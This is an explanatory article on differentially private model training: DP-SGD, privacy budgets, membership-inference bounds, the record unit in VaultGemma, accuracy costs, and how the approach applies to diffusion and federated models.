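Differential privacy, which can also protect the answers from a document store, limits the influence of every record in advance. The standard way to train a model with it is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Ordinary training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would change the loss, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. DP-SGD changes this procedure as follows:

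1. Choose a random batch of records.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record.
3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C.
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise to the total, and divide by the number of records in the batch.
5. Move the weights a small step, record the privacy cost, and repeat.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the two formulas in their current form:

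clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C / length of the gradient)

update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / batch size

The noise for each weight comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.

In a model with only two weights and a limit of C = 1, suppose Alice's record is unusual and gives a gradient of (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8), with a length of 1. Bob's gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5 and stays as it is. Clipping therefore cuts Alice's influence on this step from ten times Bob's to twice his, and nobody can move the total by more than 1. If σ is also 1, the noise on each weight is large enough to hide most of the difference her record makes.

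Every step still reveals a little, so the developer keeps a running total of the privacy loss, known as the privacy budget. Simply adding up the losses from thousands of steps would give a very large ε. The 2016 paper introduced a more exact calculation, the moments accountant. According to *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), developers could use it to prove values of ε below 10 for the same training procedure, and later work tightened the analysis further. Better accounting lets the developer prove a stronger guarantee without changing the model.

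### What does the guarantee promise?

In DP-SGD's guarantee, ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ (delta) adds a small allowance to that limit.

The allowance δ has to be tiny. If a clinic with 10,000 patients published one randomly chosen record in full, it would still meet this guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let the outcome be "the attack calls Alice a member". Its probability is the true positive rate if her record was in the training data and the false positive rate if it was not, so

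true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With a negligible δ and a false positive rate of 1%, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit |

At ε = 8 the formula gives a figure far above 100%. Exchanging the two cases gives another limit, of 99.97%, which protects nobody.

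The guarantee also limits how sure an attacker can become. If one candidate in ten is a member, an accusation against Alice has at most a 23% chance of being correct at ε = 1, and at most an 86% chance at ε = 4. These limits, which none of the empirical defences offers, apply to each person separately, over repeated runs of the training, and hold for the most unusual patient as well as the average one.

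#### Why is the measured leakage so much lower?

Aerni and colleagues also tested DP-SGD with so little noise that its formal guarantee meant nothing. The version with 88.3% accuracy had an ε above 3,000, and the version with 91.1% accuracy an ε above 100 million. They again measured the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| DP-SGD setting | Test accuracy | Ordinary images | Planted images |
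|---|---|---|---|
| More noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Less noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Least noise | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

At similar accuracy, DP-SGD leaked far less than HAMP, the best empirical defence on planted images. But DP-SGD's formal privacy guarantee was too weak to rule out an attacker finding every member of the training set.

The gap between the guarantee and real attacks exists because the guarantee has to hold in the worst case. The proof covers an attacker who sees every noisy update during training, and any dataset, including one designed to make a single record stand out. A real attacker usually sees only the finished model. Clipping alone may also provide much of the protection, since it limits the influence of the unusual records that are easiest to memorise.

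A low measured rate still doesn't show how well untried attacks would work. Protection can also disappear quickly. Between the last two rows of the table, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, while the share of planted images found rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA did better than DP-SGD at that level of accuracy, but the attack still found half of the planted images, which is hardly acceptable either.

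Aerni and colleagues conclude that researchers proposing an empirical defence should test it on the most exposed records, adapt the attack to the defence, and compare it with DP-SGD tuned to similar accuracy. Earlier comparisons used versions of DP-SGD with much lower accuracy, which made the new defences look better. This probably also explains part of why their view of DP-SGD differs from He and colleagues' rating, in which private training made the model much less useful. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) has since adopted these conclusions and calls well-tuned differential privacy a reasonable defence.

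### What counts as one record?

The guarantee covers whatever the developer treats as one record, which may be only part of a person's data. Suppose a hospital stores each visit separately and trains with ε = 2 per visit. If Alice came once, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% can detect her at most 7.4% of the time. If she came four times, the four values add up to ε = 8, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. Patients with chronic illnesses tend to visit more often, so they would get less protection even though their records are often more sensitive.

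The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in September 2025, is an example. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the training satisfies ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. But Google split long documents into several sequences and could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record, so for text that appears seven times, adding the bounds gives ε = 14.

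In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model learns essentially nothing about a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many. They write that it would be better to protect each user's data as a whole when the developer knows which data belongs to whom. A hospital knows which records belong to each patient, so it can limit each patient's total contribution to the training data.

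*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the US standards agency's advice on judging claims of differential privacy. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance company Captain Compliance, the guidelines recommend protecting all of a person's data as the safest default. They warn that protecting only single events can be surprisingly weak, for instance when someone buys coffee every day. A hospital buying a "differentially private" model should therefore ask what unit of data the guarantee protects, as well as the value of ε.

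NIST's guidelines don't set one correct value of ε. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said in the announcement that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". Howarth added that small groups tend to stand out more, so protecting them may take more noise.

### What does private training cost?

DP-SGD takes more computation than ordinary training because it needs a gradient for every record, not just the average gradient for the batch. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes computing these gradients as the slowest part of the method. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) adds that DP-SGD uses much more memory, that its results depend heavily on settings such as the clipping limit, and that it can amplify existing biases.

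Large batches reduce the harm from noise, because training adds the noise once per batch and then divides it by the batch size. VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 sequences. With its noise multiplier of 0.61 and a billion weights, the total length of the noise in each update would be about 4% of the clipping limit. With batches of 1,000 sequences, it would be about 19 times the limit and would overwhelm anything the model could learn from the text. Google trained the model on 2,048 chips for 100,000 steps, which works out to about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data.

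Despite this effort, VaultGemma scored well below Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy. The older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, is closer:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
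| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts the gap at about five years of progress. But in a test with about a million samples of training text, VaultGemma continued none of them word for word or nearly so, while all the Gemma models trained without differential privacy reproduced some. The formal guarantee is stronger evidence of protection against membership inference than this test.

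The largest loss, on general knowledge, is consistent with how DP-SGD works, because it treats a fact that appears in one document the same way as a secret that appears in one document. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that models trained this way make false statements rather than simply leaving out what they failed to learn. The researchers asked VaultGemma and other models to write encyclopaedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data was older than the articles.

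One way to lose less accuracy is to start from a model trained on public data and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning on private records. This leaves the original training data unprotected, which may be acceptable to a hospital whose concern is its own patients. But Ramesh and colleagues still found a loss of accuracy when they fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on new Wikipedia articles, including some about recent AI products. On the AI articles, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so private fine-tuning at ε = 8 had apparently taught it nothing useful about these topics, though it did not damage what the model already knew.

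In a further experiment, the researchers trained the smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of them. The experiment used few facts and a small model, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to a model with VaultGemma's huge batches. The direction of the result still matters for a hospital, because a model that summarises patients' histories has to be right about rare conditions, and private training makes rare facts the hardest to learn.

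### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. During training, the model sees each image with different amounts of noise added and learns to predict that noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (Guo, Han and Wu, 2026) argues that general defences work poorly here because a model can memorise an image at a few of these steps while its average loss looks normal. An attacker who examines the errors step by step can still identify the image as training data. DP-SGD protects such models, but the noise it adds substantially lowers the quality of the generated images.

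The defence first trains a model and estimates which groups of images it memorises at which steps. The main training then leaves out the riskiest combinations of group and step. One group of scans might be left out at steps 200 to 300, while the model still learns from other scans how to remove noise at those steps. Dropping those steps for all scans would break the sequence and spoil the generated images.

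Guo and colleagues report that their method balances privacy, image quality and computing time better than five other methods on four datasets. However, it offers no formal guarantee, and it works on groups, so an unusual scan in a group with a low average risk could remain exposed. The tests with planted images were designed to find such cases.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals can train one model together without sharing their records. Each trains on its own patients' records and sends only the changes to the weights to a central server, which combines them. The finished model can still memorise records, and an attacker can query it like any other model. Federated learning therefore also needs DP-SGD or something similar to limit what the model memorises.

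Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, report that federated learning systems now run on millions of devices with meaningful differential privacy guarantees. If the server adds the noise, however, participants have to trust it to do so, and Daly and colleagues list verifying this as a remaining challenge. Each device could instead add noise to its own data before sending anything. Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023), in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, note that this requires little trust but provably limits how useful the results can be. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* explores another solution, in which protected hardware certifies that the training followed the private procedure. A hospital could then check the guarantee without relying on the server operator's word.
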